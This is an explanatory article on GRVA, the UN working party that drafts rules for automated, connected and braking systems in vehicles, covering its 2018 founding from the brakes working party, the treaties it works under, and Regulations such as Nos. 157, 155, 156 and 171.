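# GRVA: the UN working party on automated and connected vehicles, its founding in 2018 and its mandate

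## Where GRVA stands in the UN system for vehicle rules

GRVA, the Working Party on Automated/Autonomous and Connected Vehicles, is the United Nations body that drafts international technical rules for automated driving, driver assistance, braking, steering, vehicle cybersecurity and software updates. It cannot adopt rules itself, so it submits its drafts to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), which created GRVA in June 2018 by converting its older working party on brakes and running gear. In French, "GR" stands for *groupe des rapporteurs*, the traditional name for WP.29's expert groups, and "VA" for *véhicules automatisés*, according to *Working Party on Automated and Connected Vehicles (GRVA)*, a page on GlobalAutoRegs, an index site for vehicle-regulation documents.

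### The bodies above GRVA

The parent organisation is the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), one of five regional commissions under the UN's Economic and Social Council. It dates from 1947 and has 56 member states in Europe, Central Asia and North America, according to UNECE's *World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations* (2019), the official handbook on WP.29. Its members include the United States and Canada. UNECE's Inland Transport Committee, also founded in 1947, supervises WP.29. WP.29 has been called the World Forum since March 2000, but it is still formally a working party of that committee.

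Six permanent working parties of specialists sit under WP.29: GRVA and the groups for pollution and energy (GRPE), noise and tyres (GRBP), lighting (GRE), general safety provisions (GRSG) and passive safety, meaning protection in a crash (GRSP). WP.29 meets in March, June and November. Under its rules of procedure, it cannot create or abolish a working party itself but must propose the change, with reasons, to the Inland Transport Committee. Higher bodies can also press for changes. GlobalAutoRegs' *Right-sizing and right-servicing the subsidiary architecture of ECE, draft decision* (2025) records that UNECE's Executive Committee was discussing a restructuring of subsidiary bodies in November 2025, and that the paper came up in GRVA's talks about its work programme.

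Six groups draft at once, so AC.2, the administrative committee for the coordination of work, manages WP.29's time. It meets before each WP.29 session. Its members are the chairs and vice-chairs of WP.29, of the treaty committees and of the working parties, plus representatives of the European Union, Japan and the United States. AC.2 recommends a work programme, reads the working parties' reports and identifies the items that need a decision. Much of this work is routine. In March 2026, for instance, AC.2 supported a swap of autumn session dates between GRVA and the UNECE body for road traffic, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights of interest to GRVA from the March 2026 WP.29 session*. AC.2 can only make recommendations, and WP.29 may change its agenda at any time.

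### Two treaties with different obligations

WP.29 administers three treaties. The 1997 Agreement covers periodic inspection of vehicles already on the road. The 1958 and 1998 Agreements govern new vehicles, and GRVA drafts rules under both.

The two exist side by side largely because countries check new vehicles in different ways. Under type approval, a government authority examines a type of vehicle or part before sale and declares that it conforms to the rules. The manufacturer then certifies that each unit it sells matches the approved type. Under self-certification, the system in the United States, the manufacturer itself declares that its products conform, with no official check beforehand, and the authorities may later test samples from the market.

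The 1958 Agreement centres on type approval, although it also allows self-certification. Its parties adopt numbered UN Regulations, such as UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping. A new Regulation needs the votes of four-fifths of the parties present and voting, with a quorum of half of all parties. The UN Secretary-General then notifies every party, and they have six months to object. If more than one-fifth of the parties object, the Regulation does not enter into force for any party. Otherwise it enters into force for all parties except those that have objected or given notice that they will not apply it.

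A country that applies a UN Regulation may keep its own national rules. As an alternative to those rules, it must accept any type approval that another applying country has granted under the latest version of the Regulation, without asking for further tests or paperwork. For example, if Germany and Japan both apply the Regulation on steering, a manufacturer with a German approval can use it to sell the system in Japan. If the product turns out not to conform, the country that approved it must have the problem corrected, and other countries may ban sales in the meantime. A country can also stop applying a Regulation on one year's notice.

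The European Union has great weight in votes under the 1958 Agreement because it can cast the votes of its 27 member states together. In March 2026, 35 of the Agreement's 62 parties were present and voting when its committee, AC.1, took up a GRVA text on the qualifications of testing bodies, according to the WP.29 session report on GlobalAutoRegs. That text needed unanimity because it changed a schedule to the Agreement, but a new UN Regulation would need 28 votes on the same turnout. The Union would then be one vote short of passing a Regulation alone and would have far more votes than it needs to block one.

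The 1998 Agreement does not provide for mutual recognition of approvals and leaves enforcement to each country, so governments that rely on self-certification can participate fully. The United States was the first to sign it. In UNECE's 2019 lists, Canada, China and India also belonged to this treaty but not to the 1958 Agreement, while the European Union, Japan and South Korea belonged to both. Parties to the 1998 Agreement establish global technical regulations (GTRs) by consensus vote in its executive committee, AC.3. A single objection from a party present blocks a GTR, but if that party does not explain its objection in writing within 60 days, its vote counts as a yes.

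A country that votes for a GTR takes on a procedural duty to put it through domestic rulemaking and try to decide quickly. It may decide against adoption, provided it tells the Secretary-General why within 60 days. If it remains undecided after a year, it must report on its progress annually. A country that abstains counts as not voting and takes on none of these duties. A government can therefore let a GTR through by abstaining, without promising anything, which presumably makes consensus easier to reach than it sounds.

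Neither treaty is enough alone for a subject like automated driving, because a UN Regulation would leave out the United States and China, and a GTR would give manufacturers no approval that other countries have to honour. So GRVA often writes one set of technical requirements in two legal forms, which can share the rules for what the system must do and the tests that prove it. The UN Regulation adds approval markings, information forms, production checks and dates of application, while the GTR adds a record of the technical rationale, costs and benefits that national rulemakers can draw on. The document list in GlobalAutoRegs' *Working Party on Automated and Connected Vehicles* shows that GRVA's January 2026 session had parallel drafts on automated driving systems, GRVA/2026/2 and GRVA/2026/3, and a matching pair of proposals to amend them.

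Some rules need only one form. Most papers on that list amend only UN Regulations, on subjects such as steering and emergency braking. One form can also be adopted years after the other or not at all, since failure under one treaty does not prevent adoption under the other.

### How a proposal becomes a rule

A proposal begins as a written paper submitted to WP.29. AC.2 considers whether it fits WP.29's remit and, if so, recommends it for the agenda. WP.29 then accepts it and assigns the technical work to one of the working parties.

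Much of the drafting happens one level further down, in informal working groups. GlobalAutoRegs defines these as temporary groups of government and industry experts with authority to develop proposals "without being bound by formal UN rules of procedure". WP.29 had about 40 of them in 2020, according to *Status report on WP.29 activities related to Automated and Connected Vehicles* by GRVA's secretary, Guichard (2020). Each has terms of reference that set its task and often its deadlines. For example, under the proposed mandate for the next phase of the group on automated driving systems, intermediate drafts are expected by GRVA's January 2028 session and final ones by January 2029, according to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs. An informal group can meet as often as it likes and settle most of the wording, but it cannot adopt a text.

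GRVA takes up the result in formal session. It has to weigh the best available technology, the expected benefits, and the cost of each level of strictness. The secretariat posts formal documents six weeks ahead, but delegations may also submit informal documents up to and during the meeting. The January 2026 session had ten formal documents and 42 numbered informal ones. Wording not yet agreed goes into square brackets. Once GRVA agrees on a draft, WP.29 reviews it and either sends it back for more work or submits it to AC.1 or AC.3 for the vote.

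An amendment to UN Regulation No. 13, on the braking of heavy vehicles, followed this route. GRVA agreed the text at its 23rd session, in 2025, based on formal papers as modified by informal documents. The text then received a WP.29 document number and a place on the agenda for the March 2026 session. Five days before that session opened, the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/563* (2026) committed the Union to vote for the amendment and a long list of other proposals, and allowed its representatives to accept only minor technical changes. AC.1 adopted every amendment GRVA had submitted. There is usually little left to negotiate by the time of a vote, so a country that wants different wording does better to raise it in GRVA or the informal group.

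After the vote, UN Regulations and GTRs follow different procedures. A UN Regulation goes through the six-month objection period and then enters into force. In the EU, publication in the Official Journal completes the process, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2025), which treats UN Regulations as binding on the Union under international law. A GTR enters a global registry on the day of the vote, and each country then follows its own procedure. The 2026 rules on automated driving systems were adopted in both forms. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027 as their effective date. China is writing mandatory national standards that build on the GTR and add more detailed requirements, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for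 automated driving systems* (2026).

### Who may attend, speak and vote

Sessions of WP.29 and its working parties are public. Full participants are UNECE's member countries, plus other UN members and regional organisations, such as the EU, that have joined at least one of the three treaties. The remaining UN members may take part in a consultative capacity on matters of particular concern to them.

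Industry associations, consumer groups and standards bodies also have consultative status, which lets them speak and submit papers but not vote. Most qualify through accreditation by the Economic and Social Council. AC.2 can admit others for particular sessions and agenda items. In June 2026 it authorised SAE China, a society of automotive engineers, to take part, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*.

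Industry groups have a consultative role in GRVA, but they can propose complete legal text, which only governments can vote to adopt. At the January 2026 session, OICA, the international association of vehicle manufacturers, and CLEPA, which represents European parts suppliers, jointly proposed amendments to the Regulation on steering. OICA also submitted its own alternative to a French government proposal on the same Regulation.

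WP.29 decides its internal business by simple majority. Each country has one vote, and the EU votes in place of its members. At least a third of the full participants must be present, according to an agenda note on GlobalAutoRegs. The working parties follow the same rules of procedure where appropriate. Votes that create law take place in AC.1 and AC.3, where only parties to the relevant treaty sit. American and Chinese experts can therefore help write a draft UN Regulation in GRVA, but their governments cannot vote on it in AC.1.

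### What "automated", "autonomous" and "connected" mean

GRVA's papers often refer to the driving automation scale, from Level 0 to Level 5, published by SAE International, an engineering standards organisation. At Level 0 the car may give warnings or brake in an emergency, but a human does all the sustained driving. A Level 1 system either steers or controls speed. A Level 2 system does both while the driver watches the road and stays responsible. A Level 3 system performs the whole driving task under defined conditions, such as slow motorway traffic, but a human must take over on request. A Level 4 system needs no human backup within its defined conditions, and a Level 5 system is not limited to particular conditions.

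The important step for a regulator is from Level 2 to Level 3, where driver assistance ends and an automated driving system begins. Guichard classed the lane-keeping and lane-change functions covered by the Regulation on steering as Level 2, and described the rules for automated lane keeping as the first for Level 3 and higher.

GRVA's official name includes both "automated" and "autonomous", separated by a slash. "Automated" covers any function that a machine performs in the driver's place and allows for degrees, while "autonomous" strictly implies a vehicle that depends on nothing outside itself. Many people use the words interchangeably, though SAE's standard advises against "autonomous". The acronym is also ambiguous. In 2018 AC.2 spelled it out as *véhicules autonomes*, according to the report excerpted on GlobalAutoRegs.

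"Connected" means that a vehicle exchanges data with other vehicles, roadside equipment or a network. A human can drive a connected car, and an automated car can rely on its own sensors. In a slide presentation, Guichard (2021) treated vehicular communication as a separate challenge, with a task force to review possible uses, check how existing technology performs and advise WP.29 on possible action.

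### The vehicle and the driver

WP.29 regulates vehicles. A separate UNECE body, WP.1 (the Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety), deals with what the person in the driving seat may do, and it has its own treaties. The most important for this subject is the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which sets common traffic rules and the duties of drivers.

The division matters most at Level 3. GRVA can specify how a system must monitor the driver, request a takeover, and bring the car to a safe stop if nobody responds. National traffic law, within the framework of WP.1's conventions, determines whether the driver may look away from the road while the system is driving. A car can therefore have a valid type approval for a system that its owner may not legally use as intended in a particular country.

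According to a 2019 UNECE presentation, WP.1 amended the 1968 Convention to explicitly allow the use in traffic of systems that comply with UN Regulations and GTRs. WP.29 can therefore widen the range of systems the Convention allows by adopting a new GRVA text, without a further amendment to the Convention.

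## The 2018 decision to turn the brakes working party into GRVA

### Automation work before 2018

WP.29 began work on automated driving in 2014, four years before it had a working party for the subject. According to a 2019 UNECE presentation, two groups shared the work. An informal working group on intelligent transport systems and automated driving (ITS/AD) handled definitions and general principles, and the permanent Working Party on Brakes and Running Gear (GRRF) drafted the rules for vehicles.

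GRRF, which had earlier dealt with anti-lock brakes, stability control and steer-by-wire, began its work on automation with steering. Its steering regulation, UN Regulation No. 79, allowed a car to steer itself only at up to about 10 km/h, enough for little more than parking. After 2014 GRRF lifted that limit for some "automatically commanded steering functions", in which electronics rather than the driver turn the wheels. It divided these functions into category A for remote-controlled parking, B for lane keeping and C for assisted lane changes. It also worked on emergency steering.

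This work soon overlapped with that of other working parties. French comments on an early draft raised links to emergency braking, parking aids and rear vision, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *French proposal for UN R79 based upon document ACSF-03-16*, and rear vision belonged to GRSG, the working party on general safety. Automated steering also took priority over older work, so an informal group on the braking of modular vehicle combinations (long lorries with several units) had to break off. In September 2018 it was still asking for input so that it could restart, according to the papers for GRVA's first session on GlobalAutoRegs (2018).

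ITS/AD's job was to give the working parties a common approach, and it moved slowly. Guidance for them was already on WP.29's agenda in June 2015 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Intelligent Transport Systems*, 2015). Two years later the group was still circulating a "draft for final review", which it expected to update as the technology changed (GlobalAutoRegs, *Guidance to GRs concerning Automated Driving Technology*, 2017). The March 2018 agenda included the group's proposed definitions and its principles for a future Regulation on automated vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, *Intelligent Transport Systems and automated vehicles*, 2018). WP.29 amended the principles so that they "may be treated as guidelines", according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, so they were not binding.

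ITS/AD made more progress with a task force on cybersecurity and over-the-air updates, the wireless delivery of new software to vehicles already on the road. The task force drafted one recommendation on cybersecurity and another on software updates. It held its 13th meeting on 18–20 September 2018, the week before GRVA first met, and sent GRVA both drafts with a final report. GRVA therefore started with draft texts on the subjects later covered by UN Regulations Nos. 155 and 156.

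### The Inland Transport Committee's request

Pressure for a permanent body came from the Inland Transport Committee, which ranks above the working party. At its session of 20–23 February 2018, the committee took three decisions related to automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *List of main decisions taken during the 80th (February 2018) session* (2018).

In decision No. 12 the Committee asked WP.29 and WP.1, the road traffic body, to keep developing recommendations or legal provisions that would let automated and conventional vehicles share the roads safely. In No. 13 it welcomed a joint session that GRRF and WP.1 had held in September 2017 and asked them to explore holding more. That session had covered cybersecurity and "secondary activities", things a driver might do while the car drives itself. In No. 19 the Committee asked WP.29 "to consider establishing of a dedicated subsidiary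 Working Party" for automated vehicles.

In Decision No. 19, the Committee also thanked Germany for offering to host WP.29's type-approval database temporarily, which gave UNECE time to find funding for it. The secretariat was still looking for that money, so it had good reason to be wary of the cost of a seventh working party.

There was still a case for a permanent body. WP.29's document list for June 2018 on GlobalAutoRegs (2018) includes a paper on artificial intelligence that asks whether vehicles of the same type should have identical AI performance, which is an awkward question for type approval. The week after the decision, CLEPA, the parts suppliers' association, wrote in *New task force established on Automated Vehicles* that it expected the safety assessment of highly automated vehicles to need a "completely new assessment regime".

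### Three options

AC.2, the committee that coordinates the working parties, discussed how to respond to the request and set out three options in an informal document, WP.29-175-25, which is dated 19 June 2018, the second day of the WP.29 session that decided the matter. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Vehicles* (2018) includes excerpts from the session report that describe the options and the debate.

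Under the first option, WP.29 would rename GRRF as GRVA and move certain tasks, such as tyres and coupling devices, to other working parties. The number of working parties would stay at six. This option would be quick because GRRF already had a chair, regular sessions and the experts on automated steering. Handing over tyres and couplings would also free some of its time. But the new group would have no authority over automation work elsewhere, and it would still be responsible for all the work on brakes.

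The second option was also to turn GRRF into GRVA, but GRVA would give up every task unrelated to automated vehicles and coordinate the other five working parties, as an intermediate layer between them and WP.29. Coordination was needed because automation affects lighting, seat belts, mirrors and much else outside GRRF's field, but this option would have placed one group of experts above five others of equal rank. The chairs of WP.29, GRRF and ITS/AD all pointed out that coordination was already the job of WP.29, and especially of AC.2, where the chairs of the working parties sit.

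The third option was to create GRVA as a seventh working party alongside the existing six. This most closely fit the Committee's word "dedicated". The obstacle was resources, and the chair of ITS/AD reminded delegates that any final solution had to take the constraints into account. A seventh body would presumably have needed its own meeting weeks, documents, secretariat time and government experts. WP.29 would also have had to decide which group kept the Regulation on steering, where much of the automation work was happening.

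### Positions in June 2018

The chair of ITS/AD urged a quick decision, arguing that the topic was becoming more important to governments, industry and society. Most delegations that spoke were ready to decide. Australia backed the first option, and so did France, Japan and Switzerland, "at this stage". The European Union called for it to be introduced quickly.

Support for converting GRRF was broad, but China and India saw it as a stopgap. China's priority was a seventh working party, and it had submitted a paper on the restructuring on 14 June, five days before the date on AC.2's options paper. Its representative accepted the conversion as a temporary solution in case a new body was impossible in the short term. He also wanted harmonised rules under both treaties, or at least under the 1998 Agreement, to which China belongs. India supported the first option as an immediate step but considered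 a new working party the most convenient long-term arrangement. Its representative added that all working parties were equally important, which reads as an argument against the second option.

Russia had no objection in principle to building on GRRF, and its representative noted, as the chairs had, that AC.2 was responsible for overall coordination. He said the Russian authorities needed to discuss the matter, and he reserved his country's final position.

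The United States opposed the first option. Its representative wanted clear coordination between the working parties and objected that this version of GRVA would have no coordinating role. Her argument suggests that she preferred the second option, although the session report does not record that she endorsed it. After WP.29 decided, she repeated that it had acted too quickly and on the basis of an informal document, which seemed to her government inconsistent with WP.29's terms of reference and rules of procedure. She also stated for the record that the United States did not agree to turning GRRF into GRVA.

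The procedural complaint has some merit. The options paper was at most a few days old when WP.29 acted on it, and Russia's reservation shows that at least one government had not had time to form a view. But delegates had known of the Committee's request since March at the latest, and AC.2 had submitted the paper for "possible adoption of one of the options". One country could not have blocked the decision anyway, because it required only a simple majority.

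Another difficulty was that WP.29 had no power to create or abolish a working party, though the recorded US objections do not mention this. WP.29 presented the conversion as the implementation of decision No. 19, and so treated a request to consider a new body as sufficient authority to act. Converting an existing group arguably also helped, since on paper WP.29 neither created nor abolished a working party.

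In response to the critics, WP.29 agreed that the decision was a first step, subject to review within 12 months, and that it would monitor how the new structure worked, including coordination and the allocation of resources. The EU's representative described this as a safeguard that would allow adjustments. To meet the US concern in particular, WP.29 also agreed to put the management of automation work between the working parties on its own agenda.

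### What WP.29 decided and what moved

WP.29 turned GRRF into GRVA and passed some of its work, including tyres and couplings, to existing working parties. GRVA would keep the remaining GRRF topics, take on autonomous, automated and connected vehicles, and absorb the current activities of ITS/AD, except coordination. These changes took effect immediately.

Tyres went to GRB, the working party on noise, which is now GRBP. Couplings between towing vehicles and trailers went to GRSG, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In December 2018, GRSP, the working party on passive safety, noted a recommendation from WP.29 that it add UN Regulation No. 111, on the rollover stability of tank vehicles, to its programme, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights of the first GRVA session* (2018). This transfer was apparently part of the same redistribution. CLEPA explained the new division as an attempt to balance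 the workload between the groups and keep related topics together.

Documents did not reflect the change immediately. A tyre proposal of July 2018 has a GRVA document number, although GRB was to handle it. In September, the carmakers' association OICA still sent GRVA a paper on the couplings Regulation.

GRVA had a larger remit than GRRF but kept its work on steering, emergency braking, replacement brake linings, and the braking of heavy vehicles and motorcycles. These subjects filled much of GRVA's first agenda. Of the 45 numbered informal documents for the September 2018 session, 25 dealt mainly with steering or braking, including automated systems.

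ITS/AD continued in a reduced form. In June 2019 the United Kingdom, speaking also for Japan and the United States, presented new terms of reference for a group on intelligent transport systems alone, and WP.29 adopted them, according to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs. UNECE's presentation described this group as WP.29's "eyes and ears", assigned to follow telecommunications and infrastructure issues that might affect vehicle rules.

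### Coordination and the 12-month review

WP.29 kept its promise about the agenda by widening an existing item. In June 2018, item 2.3 was titled "Intelligent Transport Systems and automated vehicles". GlobalAutoRegs' *Priority topics for automated and connected vehicles* (2018) shows that by November 2018 the title had become "Intelligent Transport Systems and coordination of automated vehicles related activities". The notes to the November 2019 agenda trace the item to the paragraph of the June 2018 report that answered the US concern, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Intelligent Transport Systems and coordination of automated vehicles related activities* (2019). The item was still on a provisional agenda that UNECE (2025) issued in April 2025.

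AC.2 continued to coordinate the working parties. GRSG noted this in April 2019, after a question from the British expert, according to GlobalAutoRegs. By then the Inland Transport Committee had also set up an executive task force to coordinate the work of WP.29 and WP.1.

The American worry was reasonable. In December 2018 the chair of GRSP already listed seat belts, frontal impact and seat strength as areas his group might have to revise because of automation. By June 2025 the working parties for noise and tyres, for pollution and energy, and for general safety each had a group screening its Regulations for automated vehicles, as the meeting calendar on GlobalAutoRegs (2025) shows. It is hard to say whether a GRVA with authority over the others would have done this work faster.

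The outcome of the review is harder to trace. In March 2019, nine months after the conversion, WP.29 asked GRVA to report in June on its proposed structure and on the terms of reference of its informal groups, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Framework document on automated/autonomous vehicles* (2019). That request concerned the groups under GRVA, whereas the United States had raised the division of labour between the six working parties.

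The 12 months ended at the June 2019 session. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN World Forum for the Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations* (2019) lists 78 documents for the session, none with a title that suggests a review of the conversion. WP.29 seems to have let the date pass without a separate decision, and the structure remained in place.

A likely reason is that the framework document on automated vehicles, which WP.29 adopted at the same session, had taken over part of the review's purpose. It sets common principles and priorities. Japan's representative had argued in March that such a document was vital for coordinating activities and resolving stakeholders' concerns. In June he introduced amendments to it on behalf of China, the EU, Japan and the United States, so the main opponent of the conversion was by then helping to write the plan for GRVA's work. WP.29 never created the seventh working party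 that China and India had wanted.

### The first sessions and their chairs

GRVA held its first session on 25–28 September 2018, three months after the decision. WP.29's November agenda still identified it as "former GRRF", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Working Party on Automated, Autonomous and Connected Vehicles (GRVA)* (2018). GRVA's chair, Bernie Frost of the United Kingdom, presented the session's results to WP.29, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Report of the GRVA on its first session*.

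The governments that had objected or hesitated in June took part from the start. The United States submitted a discussion paper, dated 3 August, on the programme of work, about six weeks after refusing to agree to the conversion. On 30 August, Russia submitted a list of possible topics for rules. China proposed that GRVA write its own terms of reference, give preference to global technical regulations under the 1998 Agreement, and work with all countries equally, whichever treaty they had joined. It also offered to provide a vice-chair.

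GRVA held its second session in Geneva from 28 January to 1 February 2019, and the British representative was still chair that March. Richard Damm of Germany probably took over at the start of 2020, since the September 2019 agenda included the election of a chair and vice-chairs for the 2020 sessions (GlobalAutoRegs, *Election of Officers*, 2019). Damm has also headed Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) since 1 February 2020, and the KBA's profile of him, *The President*, mentions both posts. He was chair by 2023 at the latest, because GRVA re-elected him by acclamation for 2024, according to a WP.29 session report on GlobalAutoRegs. The vice-chairs for 2024 were T. Naono of Japan and C. Chen of China.

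## What the mandate covers and where it stops

### One sentence and no terms of reference

GRVA's mandate is based on one sentence in the report of WP.29's June 2018 session, excerpted on GlobalAutoRegs. That sentence assigned GRVA "the remaining topics from GRRF", "activities for autonomous, automated and connected vehicles", and the work ITS/AD was doing at the time "other than coordination".

The sentence lists no Regulations and does not define its three adjectives. Other working parties already handled lamps and seats, and the sentence does not specify which group should act when an automated vehicle needs different ones. Read strictly, "other than coordination" limits only what GRVA inherited from ITS/AD, but GRVA treated it as a general limit. At its first session, in September 2018, the carmakers' association OICA and the lighting experts' group GTB both asked how the working parties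 would coordinate their work on automation. GRVA agreed that such issues "would naturally be discussed at WP.29", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *GRVA* (2018).

China asked GRVA to write terms of reference, which would have been a firmer basis for its mandate. The session report, excerpted in GlobalAutoRegs' *General Comments and Suggestions on Working Party on Automated/Autonomous and Connected Vehicles* (2018), notes that China introduced its paper but records no decision on it. In November China presented its position on GRVA's organisation to WP.29, where GlobalAutoRegs says it was "well received". GRVA apparently never wrote the terms. Its agenda for September 2026, UNECE's *Ordre du jour provisoire de la vingt-sixième session* (2026), still relies on WP.29's rules of procedure for adopting the agenda and electing officers, and cites no rules of GRVA's own.

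GRVA worked from lists instead. In the summer of 2018, its chair collected about 40 possible items from governments. GRVA concluded that it had the expertise for each of them and said it was ready to carry out any tasks WP.29 or AC.3 had set. The mention of AC.3 matters because, as Russia's expert had pointed out, only that committee can set priorities under the 1998 Agreement, and work on a GTR also needs a technical sponsor.

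In early 2019 GRVA agreed on a table of its activities and short-term priorities (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for a new GRVA structure based on document WP.29/2019/2*, 2019). By June, WP.29 had directed GRVA to use the draft framework document as guidance (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposed terms of reference for a Validation Methods for Automated Driving (VMAD)*, 2019). WP.29 can therefore redirect GRVA without renegotiating a founding text, but governments have to settle GRVA's limits case by case.

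### Automated driving: Regulation No. 157

UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control speed for long periods without further commands from the driver. Once activated, the system is "in primary control of the vehicle", in the words of the UNECE text. This puts it at Level 3 on the SAE scale.

The original version allowed such systems on highways at up to 60 km/h, which in practice limited them to congested traffic. AC.1 adopted it in June 2020 by 42 votes to none, with one abstention, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It entered into force on 22 January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties.

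Germany had sought a higher limit before that date. In September 2020 it proposed 130 km/h and, separately, provisions for automated lane changes. Eleven other delegations, including China, France and the European Commission, were broadly supportive. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Switzerland objected that the increase would be counterproductive because the country was revising its traffic rules on the basis of the 60 km/h text.

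Both changes entered into force on 4 January 2023 as the 01 series of amendments, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*. The car must also record when the system is activated and when it starts a lane change, according to Future Transport-News' *UN regulation increases automated driving speed limit to 130km/h*. GRVA has kept amending the original version alongside the 01 series. One 2026 proposal would remove the mention of 60 km/h from the introduction and require manufacturers to report critical incidents to the approval authority, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

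Regulation No. 157 defines its safety standard less exactly than its speed limits. The system must be free of unreasonable risk and must not cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*, point out that the Regulation defines neither "safety" nor "risk". It explains only "unreasonable", as a level of risk higher than that of a manual vehicle with a competent and careful driver. They read this as a relative standard that accepts some risk. That seems right for an automated vehicle on open roads, but a manufacturer and an approval authority could still disagree about what counts as harm.

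No. 157 also has to work across borders. In September 2026 GRVA was due to resume work on an OICA proposal about systems that can be active outside the country that approved them. The traffic rules that apply to a lane keeping system may differ in another country, and GRVA has no authority over those rules.

### Cybersecurity and software updates: Nos. 155 and 156

UN Regulation No. 155 requires two checks. First, an approval authority audits the manufacturer's cybersecurity management system, the processes by which the company finds, assesses and deals with threats. These processes must cover development, production and the years afterwards, until no vehicle of the type is in operation. If the authority is satisfied, it issues a certificate valid for up to three years.

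The authority then assesses the vehicle type by examining the manufacturer's risk assessment, test results and countermeasures, and by testing a vehicle to verify that the documented measures are in place. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) allows testing by sample, with a focus on the risks rated high in the assessment.

Each check covers something the other misses. A vehicle that passes a test today may be vulnerable to an attack invented in five years, so the manufacturer needs a process for noticing and responding. But good processes on paper do not prove that a particular car is protected. If the certificate expires or the authority withdraws it, the authority must reconsider the approvals of vehicle types that depended on it, and may withdraw them too.

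GRVA drafts Regulations but cannot adopt them. No. 155 also requires it to settle disagreements over how authorities apply that Regulation. Before an authority grants its first approval, it must tell the other authorities how it will judge manufacturers, and they have 14 days to comment. If the authorities cannot resolve a disagreement, GRVA must agree on a common interpretation, which they all have to follow.

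No. 156 follows the same model for software updates, with requirements for both the updates and the manufacturer's system for managing them. It matters for type approval because a wireless update can change a car's behaviour after the authority has approved it. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, guidance from the Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority, describes the aim as continued compliance with regulations, cybersecurity and vehicle safety.

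The range of vehicles covered has also grown. That guidance lists quads under No. 155 only if they have automated driving at Level 3 or above, but the 2025 text covers all two-wheelers, three-wheelers and quads with at least one electronic control unit. GRVA was due to discuss adding tractors and agricultural trailers in January 2025, according to UNECE's *Provisional agenda for the twenty-first session* (2024). Most of these vehicles do not drive themselves, so GRVA's cybersecurity work now extends well beyond automated driving.

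### Brakes and steering

GRVA inherited four older or more conventional subjects that still take up much of its time: heavy-vehicle braking (No. 13), car braking (No. 13-H), steering (No. 79) and automatic emergency braking for cars and vans (No. 152). Work on No. 152 was under way when GRVA was founded. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the informal group on emergency braking had expected to amend No. 131, the Regulation for heavy vehicles, but by September 2018 it was proposing a separate Regulation.

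Brakes and automation are closely connected. For buses and for medium and heavy lorries, No. 13 requires service brakes, the main brakes, capable of a deceleration of at least 5 metres per second squared. GRVA used the same figure when it adapted No. 157 to heavy vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

A vehicle braking at 5 m/s² loses 18 km/h every second. From 60 km/h, or 16.7 metres per second, it stops in about 3.3 seconds. Its stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, which is 16.7² ÷ (2 × 5), or about 28 metres. At the same deceleration, a vehicle travelling at 130 km/h would need about 130 metres and just over seven seconds to stop. Each second of delay before the brakes act adds 17 metres at 60 km/h and 36 metres at 130 km/h.

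An automated system that relies on braking to avoid a stationary obstacle must therefore detect it at least that far ahead. Slightly more than doubling the speed limit makes the braking distance almost five times as long. Engineers need to know how well the brakes perform to set the required range of the sensors, which is a good reason to have the same experts work on both.

WP.29 did not explain in its decision why brakes and steering stayed with the new body, but there was also a practical reason to keep them there. In 2017, on a proposal from Germany, WP.29 had asked GRRF to work on SAE Levels 3 and 4, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Moving brakes and steering elsewhere would have separated that work from the experts who had begun it.

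Later developments tied braking and steering more closely to automation. GRVA has adopted amendments for brakes with electrical transmission and worked on steer-by-wire, in which electronics carry the steering command. An automated system can send its commands through the same electronics. By 2026 a task force had reviewed GRVA's Regulations for use with automated vehicles, and GRVA had amended or was amending several of them, including Nos. 13, 13-H, 79 and 152, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

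This argument does not cover everything GRVA inherited. The group's September 2026 agenda also included motorcycle brakes and replacement brake parts, which have little to do with automation. They are probably there because GRRF already had these subjects and nobody had a pressing reason to move them.

### Hands-off lane keeping

At GRVA's first session, OICA complained that the informal group on steering was not writing rules for hands-off lane keeping as a Level 2 system. Manufacturers were already selling such systems in the United States. The group's German co-chair and the Dutch expert replied that the group classed hands-off systems as Level 3. The chair observed that OICA's priorities differed from what most manufacturers were telling the media. OICA revised its paper but could not answer GRVA's questions about technological and market priorities.

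The classification determined how much a manufacturer would have to prove, because a Level 3 system, unlike a Level 2 system, cannot rely on a supervising driver to catch its mistakes. OICA had the better case on the wording of the SAE scale, because the boundary depends on who watches the road, and a driver can do that without holding the wheel. The session report does not record the steering group's reasons, but its position makes more sense as a safety judgement, since people who let go of the wheel may soon stop paying attention and the system should be able to cope without them.

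The group's approach led to No. 157. Its revised terms of reference, before the same session, allowed for a new Regulation on automated lane keeping, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Level 2 systems had to stay within the limits of No. 79 for another six years, until UN Regulation No. 171 on driver control assistance systems entered into force on 22 September 2024. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) describes its purpose as filling "an existing regulatory gap" for systems that go beyond those limits.

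No. 171 treats these systems as Level 2. They may steer and control speed continuously, and some may start a manoeuvre themselves, but the driver remains responsible throughout. The system must monitor whether the driver is engaged, "ensuring hands-on wheel or eyes-on road or even both". The word "or" allows for a hands-off Level 2 system, which OICA had wanted, provided that the driver keeps watching the road. If the driver does not respond to the warnings, the system must bring the vehicle to a complete stop.

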